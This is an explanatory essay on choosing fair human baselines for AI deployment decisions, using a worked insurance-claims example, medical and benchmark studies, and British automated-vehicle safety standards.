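# Setting Human Baselines Honestly When Deciding Whether AI Is Good Enough to Deploy

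## What a human baseline is and how it changes the verdict on an AI

A human baseline is the measured performance of specified people on a specified task, used as the standard of comparison for an artificial intelligence (AI) system. Hospitals, insurers and public agencies need one when they consider giving work to an AI, because both the AI and the people who do the work now will make mistakes. AI researchers also collect human baselines, mostly to measure the progress of new models. An organisation deciding whether to deploy an AI wants to know, more narrowly, whether its work will be better or worse with the AI than it is today.

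An AI's error rate alone cannot show whether the AI is good enough to deploy. An error rate is the share of decisions that are wrong or, in work such as driving that has no separate decisions to count, the number of bad events per unit of exposure (crashes per million miles, for example). *Best Practice*, guidance for outside testers from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (a body of nine countries and the European Union), gives the example of a 10% test score, which could be strong or poor. A human baseline helps the tester tell which. The guidance adds that the baseline should itself be statistically robust, which many are not.

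### The claims office

Suppose an insurance office decides 100,000 claims a year, and its managers must choose between their current staff and an AI. The comparator, meaning the people or human process that supplies the baseline, is the current staff. The office also needs a reference standard, the source of the answers that count as correct. Later outcomes or a panel of experts can serve as the standard, but this office uses its senior staff.

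The office marks the AI's decisions against a reference standard. The comparator, which is easy to confuse with the reference standard, is how well people do when the office marks them in the same way. *AI in Point-of-Care Imaging for Clinical Decision Support*, a review of 20 medical studies, found that 8 compared the AI with the reference standard alone. Those 8 can show how often the AI was wrong, but not whether the doctor or nurse on duty would have been wrong more often.

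The managers' complaints log implies that 2% of staff decisions are wrong, or 2,000 a year. Senior staff also decide 1,000 randomly chosen past claims again, without seeing the original decisions, and disagree with the original in 80 cases, or 8%. The AI decides the same 1,000 claims, and the senior staff disagree with it in 70, or 7%.

| What the office compares the AI with | Human error rate | AI error rate | The AI's wrong decisions per year, compared with that standard |
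|---|---|---|---|
| A standard of no errors | 0% | 7% | 7,000 more |
| The complaints log | 2% | 7% | 5,000 more |
| Staff decisions on the same 1,000 claims | 8% | 7% | 1,000 fewer |

The AI is the same in every row. It fails against a standard of no errors, as any system would. According to the log, it makes errors three and a half times as often as the staff. When the same reviewers mark both on the same cases, the AI does slightly better than the staff.

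The second row is misleading because the office counted the AI's errors and the staff's errors in different ways. Reviewers looked for the AI's mistakes, while the staff's mistakes entered the log only if a customer complained. A customer who was paid too much has no reason to complain, and some who were paid too little will give up without complaining. If the senior staff are right about the 80 claims, the log holds about one error in four and misses the rest through underreporting.

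The third row is the fair comparison, but it is not a strong result. The AI leads by only ten claims. Sampling error alone means the staff's true rate could be anywhere from about 6% to 10%, so a different 1,000 claims might have put the staff ahead. The senior staff also make mistakes, which will account for some of the 80 and the 70, and the office has to correct for them before it trusts either figure.

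Two similar error rates can come from different kinds of error. If handlers on average pay too little for water damage, they have a bias, which is the average error, in one direction, of a set of judgments. If two handlers settle the same file for different sums, that is noise, which is unwanted variation among judgments that should be the same. A handler who judges the same file differently on Monday and on Friday also adds noise. Interrater reliability measures how far two raters agree. It is the correlation between their scores of the same people or cases, and it runs from 0, no agreement beyond chance, to 1. Reliability can be high even when the raters are wrong, because two handlers with the same bias will agree with each other. An AI that always gives the same answer to the same file has none of this noise, but it will repeat any bias it has across all 100,000 claims.

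The overall rate also counts all mistakes equally, even when some do more harm than others. In one study listed in the imaging review, the AI caught 70 of 76 positive cases and local radiologists caught 25. Among 3,629 negative cases, the AI raised 198 false alarms and the radiologists 25. In total, the radiologists made 76 mistakes and the AI made 204, but anyone who cares mainly about missed disease would still choose the AI. The claims office faces a similar choice between refusing valid claims and paying invalid ones.

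### The same turn in a real test

The verdict can change in this way in real tests too. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave people and 20 AI models the same 960 questions about images and varied only the conditions for the people. When participants saw each image for 80 milliseconds and read the question afterwards, they got 67% right, and 13 of the 20 models beat them. When they read the question first and looked for as long as they liked, they got 81% right, and only 6 models beat them. So whether 7 of the models counted as better than people depended on how the people were tested, a detail that most reports on such tests leave out.

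Even the 81% may be too low for parts of the test. The stronger models often correctly answered questions that most participants got wrong, and about three quarters of those questions came from three sets of images that made up only 30% of the test. The researchers suspect that the targets were too small to make out on a fixed-size screen. Participants could not zoom in, though a person doing this work for a living would.

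### Baselines that are too strong and too weak

A baseline can be wrong in either direction, and both faults do damage.

A baseline that is too high keeps out a system that would help. This can happen when the baseline is idealized, meaning it reflects how people ought to perform instead of how they performed when measured. In the comparison of people and AI in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), the human score is 100% on two tests, one of office tasks and one of household chores for robots, because the test designers chose tasks that people routinely do. That may be good enough for charting research progress, but it is a poor basis for deployment decisions, since people sometimes fail at tasks they can do. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) treats this mistake as part of what some philosophers call anthropocentric bias, which includes holding models to standards that people would not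 meet either.

Unrecorded errors have the same effect but are harder to notice, because a figure from a log looks like a measurement. If the claims office's managers reject the AI for failing to match the logged 2% error rate, they keep a process that gets 8% of decisions wrong. On these figures, about 1,000 more customers a year receive a wrong decision than would with the AI.

A human baseline that is too weak can lead to the deployment of a harmful system. A baseline is usually too weak because the people tested were unmotivated, lacked their normal tools or were not qualified for the task. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) examined the human scores on SuperGLUE, a well-known set of language tests on which the best systems of the time beat people in 6 of 10 tasks. On one of those tasks, the human score came from online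 workers who earned an average of $3.60 an hour. On another, people answered 18% of yes-or-no items wrongly, and nobody had reported their pay.

Lack of qualification probably explains a more famous human error rate. In 2015 researchers announced that their model was the first to surpass human performance on ImageNet, a collection of photographs to be sorted into 1,000 classes. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine-learning textbook, traces the human error rate behind the announcement, 5.1%, to one person who had practised on 500 images and then labelled 1,500. Much of the difficulty was in classifying dogs. Without the dog classes, the best human labeller's error rate fell below 1.3%. The 5.1% was an honest measurement of that person on that task, but it is a poor guide to how well people who know dog breeds would do.

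Whether a baseline is too weak therefore depends on the decision. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes testing a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, under the same instructions and with the same tools as the AI. This seems reasonable for that framework, which aims to compare an AI's general abilities with those of people at large. It would be much too weak for the claims office, because most adults have never handled a claim, and an AI could easily beat them and still do worse than the staff it replaced.

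### Who gains from each fault

A human baseline set too high protects people who benefit from the current process. In the claims office, these include handlers who fear for their jobs and managers who have reported a 2% error rate for years and would not want to explain an 8% rate. Some people gain nothing from a high baseline but set one out of caution, because a new machine's mistakes attract blame that routine human mistakes seldom do.

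A baseline that is too weak helps whoever sells the AI or wants the savings from it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) argues that claims of superiority over humans depend on "quietly choosing a favorable reference class", and that the party making the claim usually picks the tasks as well. The paper adds that this does not show the result is false, but a buyer should still ask who chose the people the AI was compared with.

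Some sellers claim human-level performance without testing for it. In January 2025 the FTC, the US consumer-protection regulator, approved a final order against DoNotPay, a company that had advertised its service as "the world's first robot lawyer". According to the complaint, the company had never tested whether the service worked at the level of a human lawyer. The order requires the company to pay $193,000 and to stop claiming that the service performs like a real lawyer unless it has evidence.

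A seller can also make an AI look better by talking about human weakness, without giving any figures. The University of Exeter news release *Drawing attention to the limitations of human decision making* describes a survey of 11,000 people in eight European countries. Half judged the risk of discrimination by human recruiters first, and half judged the risk from AI first. Those who began with the humans saw the AI more favourably, although they had learned nothing about how well it worked. Florian Stoeckel, one of the researchers, warned that people who want the public to accept AI may stress human failings and never show that their own system is fair. This is a real objection to raising human error at all in a debate about AI. The best reply is to measure the staff and the AI on the same cases, as the claims office did.

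### How common human-level claims are, and what reviewers find

Claims that AI has reached human level are now routine. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) plots the score of each year's best model as a percentage of the human baseline on eleven tests. It finds that models meet or exceed the baseline on several long-running tests, including ImageNet and SuperGLUE, with the human scores just described. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement quotes the ARC Prize Foundation, which tests how well a system learns unfamiliar game-like environments. According to the foundation, the model beat the human baseline for efficiency on 96% of levels and had in effect reached human level on that test.

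Comparisons between AI and humans often include no data from people. *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (2025) criticizes the surprising number of evaluations that claim to measure human-like performance without human data. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of papers that introduce tests for language models, counted 146 with a human baseline and 305 without. Kang and colleagues audited 101 reports on image-question tests and found that 52 had no human baseline and another 28 gave a human score without the number of people tested.

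Where human data exist, reviewers keep finding the same weaknesses. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) lists small samples of whoever was easy to recruit, different test items for people and for models, and no report of uncertainty. SuperGLUE tested people and models on different items in almost every task, and in one task people answered only 3% of the questions that the systems answered. Medical studies are better at including professionals but don't always include enough of them. *Externally validated and clinically useful machine learning algorithms to support patient-related decision-making*, a review of cancer tools, found an average of 12 clinicians for each model and a minimum of one. *Comparing Diagnostic Accuracy of Clinical Professionals and Large Language Models* rated 20 of 30 studies at high risk of bias, meaning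 design flaws that could distort the result.

Poor reporting makes these faults hard for outside readers to spot. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models in chemistry and biology, asks for the number of participants, their qualifications, how the testers recruited them, the conditions they worked under and any important differences between their test and the AI's. Without these facts, a reader cannot tell whether a baseline is too high or too low.

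### The order of the steps

The claims office should choose its comparator before anyone sees the AI's score, because a manager who already knows that the AI gets 7% wrong can pick the comparator that gives the answer they want. It then settles the reference standard, since nobody can count errors without an agreed correct answer. Next it estimates the human error rate, first from records of everyday work and then, where the records are thin, by testing people under controlled conditions. It measures how much its handlers differ from one another and from their own earlier judgments, and decides how far it can rely on supervisors' ratings of them. After that, it compares the AI with the full range of its staff, from the weakest handler to the best, and checks any published comparisons the seller has supplied. Finally, it decides whether to deploy. That decision should rest on a non-inferiority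 margin, the largest shortfall against the human baseline that the managers agreed in advance to accept.

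## Choosing which people to compare the AI with

For most deployment decisions, the fairest comparison is with whoever would do the work if the organisation did not use the AI. In the claims office that means the current staff, who get 8% of decisions wrong. An organisation sometimes has good reason to choose someone else, because it wants to hold a machine to a higher standard than its staff or has no staff for some of the work. Often, though, it uses the only human performance figure available, which may describe people very unlike its own staff.

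### The average worker and the office's own staff

The managers could look up an error rate for claims handlers in general. That figure would cover more people than one office employs, and the managers wouldn't have to test their own staff. But it would describe handlers with different training who see different claims. If the office's staff are better than average, an AI could beat the industry figure and still make more mistakes than the people it replaced. If they are worse than average, the managers might reject an AI that would have helped.

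The office's own staff are the better comparison, as long as the managers pick the people whose work the AI would do. If the AI would take only simple claims, the managers should compare its error rate with the staff's error rate on simple claims, which is probably below 8%. If it would replace the temporary handlers who cover busy months, the managers need those handlers' error rate.

### Experts and non-experts

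Medical research shows how much the verdict on an AI can depend on whether it is compared with ordinary practitioners or experts. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of diagnostic performance* (Takita, Kabata and colleagues, 2025) pooled 83 studies that asked AI models to diagnose patients from written cases or images. The models were right 52.1% of the time on average. Seventeen of the studies also tested physicians.

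| Comparator | Physicians' lead over the AI (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All physicians | 9.9 | −2.3 to 22.0 |
| Non-expert physicians | 0.6 | −14.5 to 15.7 |
| Expert physicians | 15.8 | 4.4 to 27.1 |

Only the last interval excludes zero. One person could therefore truthfully report from this review that the AI did not differ significantly from physicians, and another that it was clearly worse than experts. A hospital should use the row closest to whomever the patient would otherwise see, which is the non-expert row for a junior doctor at night and the expert row for a specialist.

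The confidence interval for the non-expert comparison is wide enough for either side to be about 15 points better, so the result does not show that the AI and the non-experts were equally good. Takita and colleagues also rated 76% of the studies at high risk of bias, mainly because the test sets were small or the models' training data was unknown. *In the search for the perfect prompt in medical AI queries* adds that the review did not examine in detail how researchers had worded their prompts.

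The models are also old. The review covers studies published up to June 2024, and most of them tested GPT-4 (54 studies) or GPT-3.5 (40), which OpenAI released in 2023 and 2022. Some newer models in the review, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, did not differ significantly from the experts, but at most four studies tested each. So the 52.1% figure is a poor guide to what current systems can do. The gap between the two groups of physicians is more likely to last, and a newer AI could still score between them.

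In the claims office, the experts are the senior staff. They do not decide ordinary claims, so comparing the AI with them would measure it against a service the office does not offer. They also supply the reference standard, so judging them against it would inflate their scores.

### The best of several people

Some tests give each task to several people and keep the best result. This produces a much higher human baseline than any of those people could reach alone.

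Suppose each person solves a task with probability *p*, and one person's success does not depend on another's. Each fails with probability 1 − *p*, so all *k* people fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

If a task counts as solved when anyone in the group solves it, two people who each solve half the tasks give a baseline of 1 − 0.5² = 75%. Three such people give 87.5%, although none of them is any better at the work. For two people who each solve a share *p* of the tasks, the baseline is *p*(2 − *p*), which is 2 − *p* times what one person achieves. The second person therefore almost doubles the baseline on tasks that few people can solve and barely changes it on easy ones. In practice the increase is usually smaller, because people tend to fail the same tasks.

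Graded scores rise in the same way when a test keeps the best of several people's scores. If scores follow a bell curve, the better of two people will on average score 0.56 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of three 0.85. Using more people per task therefore sets a higher bar, even when the people are no more skilled. Running an AI five times and keeping its best answer can inflate its score in the same way if each person gets only one attempt.

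*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) used a best-of-several human baseline to test how well AI models plan machine-learning experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn paid 24 experts, who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, NVIDIA and the University of Oxford, to attempt eight research tasks. The expert or model under test chose the experiments, and a separate AI wrote the code and ran them. At least two experts tried each task, and the best attempt became the baseline. Each AI model's results were averaged over six runs per task, so the test compared an AI's typical run with the best human attempt.

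Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 beat this baseline. It matched the expert scores with 2.3 times less computing (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), and a run cost about a thirtieth as much as an expert's. Comparing the model with the best expert attempt makes this result more convincing, since a model that beats that attempt would probably beat a typical expert by more. But it also makes a near miss hard to interpret. The older Opus 4.8 scored 0.84, where 1 means level with the best expert attempt, and may well have been as good as a typical expert.

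*AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) reports both human scores for each task, so readers can see how using only the better one changes the comparison. Two people tried each of seven tasks, which involved building AI agents for business jobs such as checking invoices. They were compared with an agent running Opus 4.8, whose score was the average of three successful builds. On a scale from 0 to 1, the agent averaged 0.54 across the seven tasks. The weaker human attempts averaged 0.49, all the human attempts 0.58 and the stronger ones 0.66. The agent beat the weaker person on four tasks, the average of the two on three, and the stronger person on only one. These counts are imprecise because only two people tried each task, but the agent looks close to human level or well short of it depending on which human score is used.

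A best score is also unstable, because it depends on how well one person happened to perform. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, the Google DeepMind framework that proposes testing a sample of educated adults, notes that the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify. It recommends reporting the percentage of people the system outperforms.

### Two people checking each other

A best-of-several score is realistic only if the organisation can tell which answer is best. Sometimes a test can show this, as when two programmers write the same function and only one version works. A claims office usually can't tell, but it can have two handlers decide each claim separately and send disagreements to a third. Many breast-screening programmes use a similar arrangement, with two radiologists reading each scan.

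If each handler gets 8% of yes-or-no claims wrong, and their mistakes are independent, the error rates are:

| Comparator | Error rate | Verdict on an AI with a 7% error rate |
|---|---|---|
| One handler per claim | 8% | Slightly better |
| Two handlers, and a third if they disagree | 1.8% | Much worse |
| The better of two handlers' answers, chosen with hindsight | 0.6% | Much worse |

The office could come close to the middle row, but its error rate would be slightly above 1.8% because difficult claims will mislead all three handlers. It would also need about 215,000 decisions a year instead of 100,000. This is the right comparison if the office already works this way, or if it would spend the AI's budget on a second handler. Otherwise, it would be rejecting the AI in favour of a process it has no plans to use.

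### People with their usual tools

People should normally have the tools they use at work, and for many jobs these now include AI. Jaffe and Sherburn did not let their experts use AI to design experiments or interpret the results, though an AI wrote the code for them. Srivastava and colleagues let their participants use Claude Code, an AI programming assistant, with Opus 4.8. Their agent ran on the same model, so they were in effect comparing the model alone with a person using it. The participants found out 83% of a simulated business user's requirements, compared with 59% for Opus 4.8 and 65% for the best model.

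Both rules are defensible. A researcher who wants to know what people can do unaided has reason to ban AI. An employer whose staff already use AI needs to know how well they work with it. If half the claims handlers already ask a chatbot to summarise long files, the managers should test their performance with the chatbot.

However, the chatbot may not make the handlers better. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a trial in which Goh and colleagues gave 50 physicians difficult written cases. Those with GPT-4 scored a median of 76%, and those with only conventional resources scored 74%, a difference that chance could easily explain. A baseline of physicians with AI would therefore have been almost the same as a baseline without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The model is old, and the trial did not establish why it helped the physicians so little.

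### Adults at large

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* goes to the opposite extreme from TasteVal's experts and compares AI with educated adults. It requires them to have an upper secondary education because many real situations call for knowledge people acquire through schooling. The paper does not offer this comparison as a test for deployment, and says that an organisation with a specific use in mind must also evaluate the system on the work it will do there.

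Ordinary adults are the right comparison when the AI would do a task they now do themselves. If the insurer offered customers an AI that filled in claim forms, the managers should compare it with customers filling in the forms themselves. Experienced handlers would make far fewer mistakes, but most customers have no handler to help them.

### The careful worker: British law on automated vehicles

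An organisation can also compare an AI with an idealized baseline, meaning a person who does the job as it should be done. Britain has adopted such a baseline for self-driving vehicles after a long public argument about the alternatives.

The Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, which advise on law reform, consulted on three standards and reported the results in January 2022. From the most to the least demanding, an automated vehicle would have to be:

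- as safe as a competent and careful human driver
- as safe as a human driver who does not cause an accident through their own fault
- safer, overall, than the average human driver

Of 89 respondents, 22 preferred the first, 5 the second and 24 the third. The other 38 wanted a variation or something else entirely.

The first and third standards are far apart because competent and careful drivers cause very few accidents, while the average covers everyone on the road, "from the safe to the distracted, drowsy, drunk, drugged or disqualified". Developers who preferred the average argued that a higher bar would delay vehicles that could already prevent deaths. The Commissions pointed out that if vehicles only had to match the average, regulators would have to accept, as part of normal operation, occasional crashes of the kind that courts send drunk drivers to prison for. This is a good reason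 to expect public anger, but a fleet that caused fewer deaths overall would still save lives.

Some respondents thought all three standards were too low. Transport for London, which aims to eliminate deaths and serious injuries on the city's transport network by 2041, wanted vehicles to be safer than a competent and careful driver. Others said an automated bus should be compared with other buses, which are much safer than motor vehicles as a whole, and a vehicle that uses motorways should be compared with the record of motorway driving. The insurers' association and the research body Thatcham Research proposed comparing automated vehicles with cars that have the most advanced driver assistance, in effect with people using the best available tools. The Commissions concluded that the level of safety was a political choice for ministers.

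The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* requires the Transport Secretary to prepare a statement of safety principles that aims to ensure that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and that their use makes road safety in Great Britain better "than it would otherwise be". Both Houses of Parliament must approve the statement, and no vehicle can be authorised under the Act until the statement takes effect.

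The second test is about consequences, so a vehicle could pass one test and fail the other. If careful automated taxis drew passengers off buses, the roads might become more dangerous even though every taxi drove well. Vehicles that drove slightly better than the average driver might save lives, but the Act would keep them off the road if they fell short of a careful driver. This is a drawback of using an idealized baseline, and the claims office would face a similar one if it required its AI to match a handler who follows the manual perfectly and is never rushed.

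The Department for Transport's consultation paper *Automated vehicles* (June 2026) proposes to set the standard at "equivalent to" careful and competent drivers, the lowest level the Act allows. The department considers this a higher standard than the average driver because the average includes skilled people who are not always careful, and drivers who are impaired, distracted or drunk. The reasoning is sound, but it does not show how much safer the careful driver is. The paper also cites the crash record of the American operator Waymo as evidence that current automated vehicles outperform the average driver.

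The phrase "careful and competent driver" has no agreed definition. It is already the Department for Transport's legal benchmark for human driving, but in practice people describe it through examples. When the department asked for evidence in 2025, respondents listed behaviours such as anticipating hazards and obeying traffic law. According to the department's summary of the 80 responses, a few argued that case law contains no absolute standard from which to derive a definition. *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research*, by Csuvar, Houghton and colleagues, also reports the lack of a clear definition. Participants in the workshops they ran for the department often found the phrase ambiguous, and accepted it more readily once they understood that it meant better than the average driver.

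Many respondents to the call for evidence thought the standard too low. They said that it was undemanding even for people, let alone for machines that never get distracted, and that it implied accepting today's deaths and injuries. The public might also forgive a machine less readily than a person. In an earlier consultation, the UK government counted 56% of respondents for the standard and 39% against, and none of the opponents called it too strict.

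The department mainly answers that nobody has defined a higher standard or shown how to measure one. Respondents suggested many of the same behaviours for a higher standard as they had for the careful driver. The lack of a definition or measure is a weak argument for the lower standard, because the department cannot measure that standard directly either. It rejected a numerical target for crashes because early fleets will be too small to give reliable figures and police records miss some collisions. The Commissions had cited an estimate that it would take 8.8 billion miles to show, with 95% confidence, a fatality rate 20% below the American average. The department's other reasons are stronger. A higher standard would go beyond a draft United Nations regulation that uses the same careful-driver test, and it would probably delay vehicles that could improve safety.

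The department proposes to check whether vehicles behave as careful drivers do before authorising them, rather than count their crashes. It assumes that good behaviour will lead to fewer crashes, which only records from the road can confirm. Two details would make the ideal driver easier to measure. One of the ten draft principles requires any human data used for comparison to come from similar places and to represent British drivers who are unimpaired, attentive and law-abiding. The Dutch vehicle authority goes further and defines a careful and competent driver as one good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners, so a tester could find such drivers and watch them drive.

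The consultation was due to close in September 2026, and Lightwood (2026) told Parliament in *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles* that ministers would lay the final statement before it in 2027. ITS UK, a transport-technology body, had preferred the no-fault standard in the Commissions' consultation because it seemed the most practical. It supported the new draft in its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026), published on 10 September. The government appears not to have published a response by early December 2026.

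### When nobody would do the work

Sometimes the alternative to an AI is no service at all, as in a clinic with no specialist within reach. There is no human error rate to beat, so the organisation has to compare outcomes with the AI to outcomes without it. The Act's second test follows the same logic. Takita and colleagues suggest that AI models might help where medical resources are limited, even though the models they reviewed were wrong almost half the time. Whether such a model helps depends on the effects of its mistakes. A patient who hears a wrong diagnosis may stop looking for the right one and end up worse off than with no diagnosis.

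A baseline of "no service" is easy to abuse, because almost any system looks good by comparison. An employer can create a shortage by leaving posts unfilled, then present the AI as the only option. Before accepting this baseline, a decision-maker should ask what it would cost to hire someone, and whether a person could do the work remotely or a few days later.

The claims office has no such gap, since its staff decide every claim. Before testing anything, its managers should write down that they will compare the AI with one ordinary handler from their own office for each claim, working with the usual software, on a random sample of the claims the AI would take over. They can also compare the AI with senior staff or pairs of handlers, but they should say in advance which comparison they will base their decision on.

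## Establishing the right answers against which people and AI are marked

Measuring an error rate requires a set of correct answers. In the claims office, senior staff supply those answers, and their own mistakes probably explain some of their 80 disagreements with the handlers and 70 with the AI. The managers need to know how often the senior staff are wrong, and whether they tend to be wrong about the same claims as the handlers or the AI.

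### Where right answers come from

The most convincing answer is often the actual outcome, such as whether a borrower repaid a loan. But outcomes take time, and organisations usually see only a record of them. Courts, for example, know about arrests but not about every offence. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler et al., 2024) cites research showing that the gap between arrests and offences is not random. If police watch one neighbourhood more closely, its residents will be arrested more often for the same behaviour, and a judge or an AI that rates them as riskier will look accurate.

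A stronger test, such as a biopsy after a suspicious scan, shows sooner whether the scan was right, but not always whether the finding matters. Ma, Semsarian and colleagues (2023), in *Should low-risk DCIS lose the cancer label?*, reviewed evidence on DCIS, abnormal cells confined to the milk ducts of the breast. One study followed 239 women with low-risk DCIS who had no surgery or radiotherapy, and estimated that 6.5% developed invasive cancer in the same breast within seven and a half years. If an AI flagged every such case, the biopsy would mark it right each time, though many of the women might never have come to harm. The follow-up studies all had a high risk of bias, so the figure is uncertain.

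When no test can establish the right answer, organisations often use a panel of experts. In another study in the same review, practising pathologists agreed with an expert panel on 83% of high-grade cases but only 46% of low-grade ones. The study counted the panel's answers as correct, so it cannot show how many of the disagreements arose because the panel was wrong.

A written rule, such as the wording of an insurance policy, gives every reviewer the same starting point. But it covers only the cases its drafters foresaw, and people still have to apply it. If the rule is bad, a claims handler who follows it exactly will get full marks for unfair decisions.

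Majority voting is cheap and needs no senior experts, but the majority can be narrow. In one study reviewed by Ma and colleagues, five breast specialists diagnosed 105 borderline cases. All five agreed on 32 cases. On another 26, only three agreed, so one changed vote could have removed the majority.

Marking people against a majority vote also favours those who voted. Suppose three handlers each get 8% of yes-or-no claims wrong, independently of one another, and the office treats their majority decision as correct. A handler differs from the majority only when both colleagues disagree with her, which happens on 0.08 × 0.92² + 0.92 × 0.08² = 7.4% of claims. An AI that also gets 8% wrong, but has no vote, differs from the majority on 9.5%, so it looks worse than the handlers even though it is as good. The office can avoid this by marking each handler against colleagues' votes only, and marking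 the AI against panels of the same size.

### Three pathologists, 199 tumours

Even a panel of specialists applying a numerical rule can be unreliable. Hondelink, Hüyük and colleagues (2021), in *Development and validation of a supervised deep learning algorithm*, had three experienced pathologists score the same 199 lung cancer samples without seeing each other's scores. Each estimated the share of tumour cells carrying the protein PD-L1, which helps doctors decide who should receive immunotherapy. The scores fall into three bands: below 1%, 1% to 49%, and 50% or more.

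All three pathologists chose the same band for 124 samples, or 62%. Any two of them agreed 75% of the time. An earlier study cited in the paper found that an hour's training did not improve agreement.

At least one pathologist must have chosen the wrong band in each of the other 75 samples, whatever the right band was. That makes at least 75 wrong readings out of 597, or 12.6%. The true error rate is probably higher, since all three could also have agreed on a wrong answer. A hospital that marked an AI against just one of them would therefore be using answers that are wrong, on average, at least one time in eight.

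The researchers used the average of the three scores instead, which should be steadier. Their own criteria also allow using patients' response to treatment, which would be closer to what doctors want to know.

### Correcting for a fallible reference standard

An organisation that knows roughly how often its reference standard is wrong can correct for those errors. Suppose each decision has two possible answers, such as paying or refusing a claim. Let *e* be the handlers' true error rate, *r* the reference standard's error rate, and *d* the rate at which the handlers disagree with the standard. Suppose also that their mistakes are independent, so a handler is just as likely to be wrong on a claim the senior staff got wrong as on any other.

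The two disagree when exactly one of them is wrong:

*d* = *e*(1 − *r*) + *r*(1 − *e*) = *e* + *r* − 2*er*

When both are wrong they agree, and the handler's mistake goes unnoticed. Solving for the true error rate gives

*e* = (*d* − *r*) / (1 − 2*r*)

If the senior staff are wrong on 3% of claims, the handlers' error rate falls from 8% to (0.08 − 0.03) / 0.94 = 5.3%, and the AI's falls from 7% to 4.3%. Of the 80 disagreements between the handlers and the senior staff, about 52 would be the handlers' mistakes and 28 the senior staff's. The handlers would also have made one or two mistakes that nobody noticed, because the senior staff made them too.

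To arrive at the 3% figure, the office could fully investigate 200 of the 1,000 claims, with site visits and receipts, and count how often the senior staff were wrong. If it found six mistakes, its estimate would be 3%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 6%.

| Error rate of the senior staff | Handlers' corrected error rate | AI's corrected error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.0% | 7.0% |
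| 1% | 7.1% | 6.1% |
| 3% | 5.3% | 4.3% |
| 6% | 2.3% | 1.1% |

The AI's lead over the handlers stays at about one percentage point however often the senior staff are wrong, because the senior staff's mistakes count equally against both sides. The ratio between the two error rates changes much more: the AI makes an eighth fewer mistakes than the handlers if the senior staff are never wrong, and half as many if they are wrong 6% of the time. A seller who says the AI "halves errors" may be relying on a guess about how often the senior staff are wrong.

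The correction can also give an impossible answer. If the senior staff were estimated to be wrong on 8% of claims, the formula would give the AI a negative error rate, a sign that the estimate was too high or that the mistakes were not independent.

### When mistakes are shared

The weakest part of this calculation is the assumption that senior staff and handlers make mistakes independently. Senior staff were once handlers, and they probably trained many of the current ones. If they taught handlers to refuse a type of water damage that the policy in fact covers, they will mark those refusals as correct. The AI may make the same mistakes if it learned from claims that senior staff labelled.

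Let *b* be the share of claims on which both the handler and the reference standard are wrong. The disagreement rate is then *d* = *e* + *r* − 2*b*, so *e* = *d* − *r* + 2*b*. If the mistakes are independent, *b* is *er* and this becomes the earlier formula. In the extreme case where the handlers make every mistake that the senior staff make, *b* equals *r* and the handlers' true error rate is *d* + *r*, or 11%.

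| Whose mistakes overlap fully with the senior staff's | Handlers' true error rate | AI's true error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's (independent mistakes) | 5.3% | 4.3% |
| The handlers' | 11% | 4.3% |
| The AI's | 5.3% | 10% |
| Both | 11% | 10% |

Every row is consistent with the same 80 and 70 disagreements. The AI would prevent about 6,700 wrong decisions a year if only the handlers share the senior staff's habits, but add about 4,700 if only the AI shares them. Complete overlap and complete independence are both unlikely, and this kind of review cannot show how much overlap the office has.

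The lung cancer study is an example of this risk. Hondelink and colleagues built an algorithm to score the samples, and two of the three pathologists on the panel supervised the annotations it learned from. The researchers tested it on 139 samples not used in training, so it could not rely on memorised answers, but it could still have learned the two pathologists' habits.

The algorithm chose the same band as the panel's average 79% of the time, compared with 75% agreement between any two pathologists. Shared habits may explain some of this. The algorithm also had a steadier target, because an average of three scores varies less than one colleague's score. Comparing each pathologist with the average of the other two would have been fairer.

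More data of the same kind won't settle the matter. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* notes that biased labels cannot be detected from observational data alone, and that researchers may need a planned experiment or a comparison with another outcome. The claims office could bring in reviewers from another insurer, since they did not train its staff. It should also ask the seller which people's decisions the AI learned from. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets*, a set of recommendations for medical data, asks dataset makers to state who chose the labels and how they produced them. Buyers of any AI can ask for the same information.

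### Agreement with a label is not accuracy

Sometimes an AI disagrees with the answer key because the key is wrong. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan et al., 2026) collected 50 unpublished theoretical physics calculations from experts, who also supplied the solutions. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at first seemed to have failed several. When the researchers went back to the experts, they found subtle errors in the original solutions, and the AI's answer was right in each of these cases. Its final score was 49 out of 50.

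The paper does not report how many solutions were wrong, but with 50 problems, even three errors would make 6% of the answer key wrong. The solutions came from specialists working on problems they had chosen. Chandra and colleagues also found two questions that did not fully specify which conventions to use, and adjusted the marking to allow for the different choices they saw.

Checking the answer key where an AI disagrees with it is sensible, but it misses any mistake that the expert and the AI both made. Checking only the AI's disagreements can also distort a comparison with people. Suppose the claims office investigated only the 70 claims on which the AI and the senior staff disagreed. If the senior staff are wrong 3% of the time, independently of the AI, about 29 of the 70 disagreements would be the senior staff's mistakes. The AI's error rate would fall to 4.1% while the handlers' stayed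 at 8%, so the AI would seem to make about half as many errors as the handlers. Investigating the handlers' 80 disagreements in the same way would lower their error rate to 5.2%.

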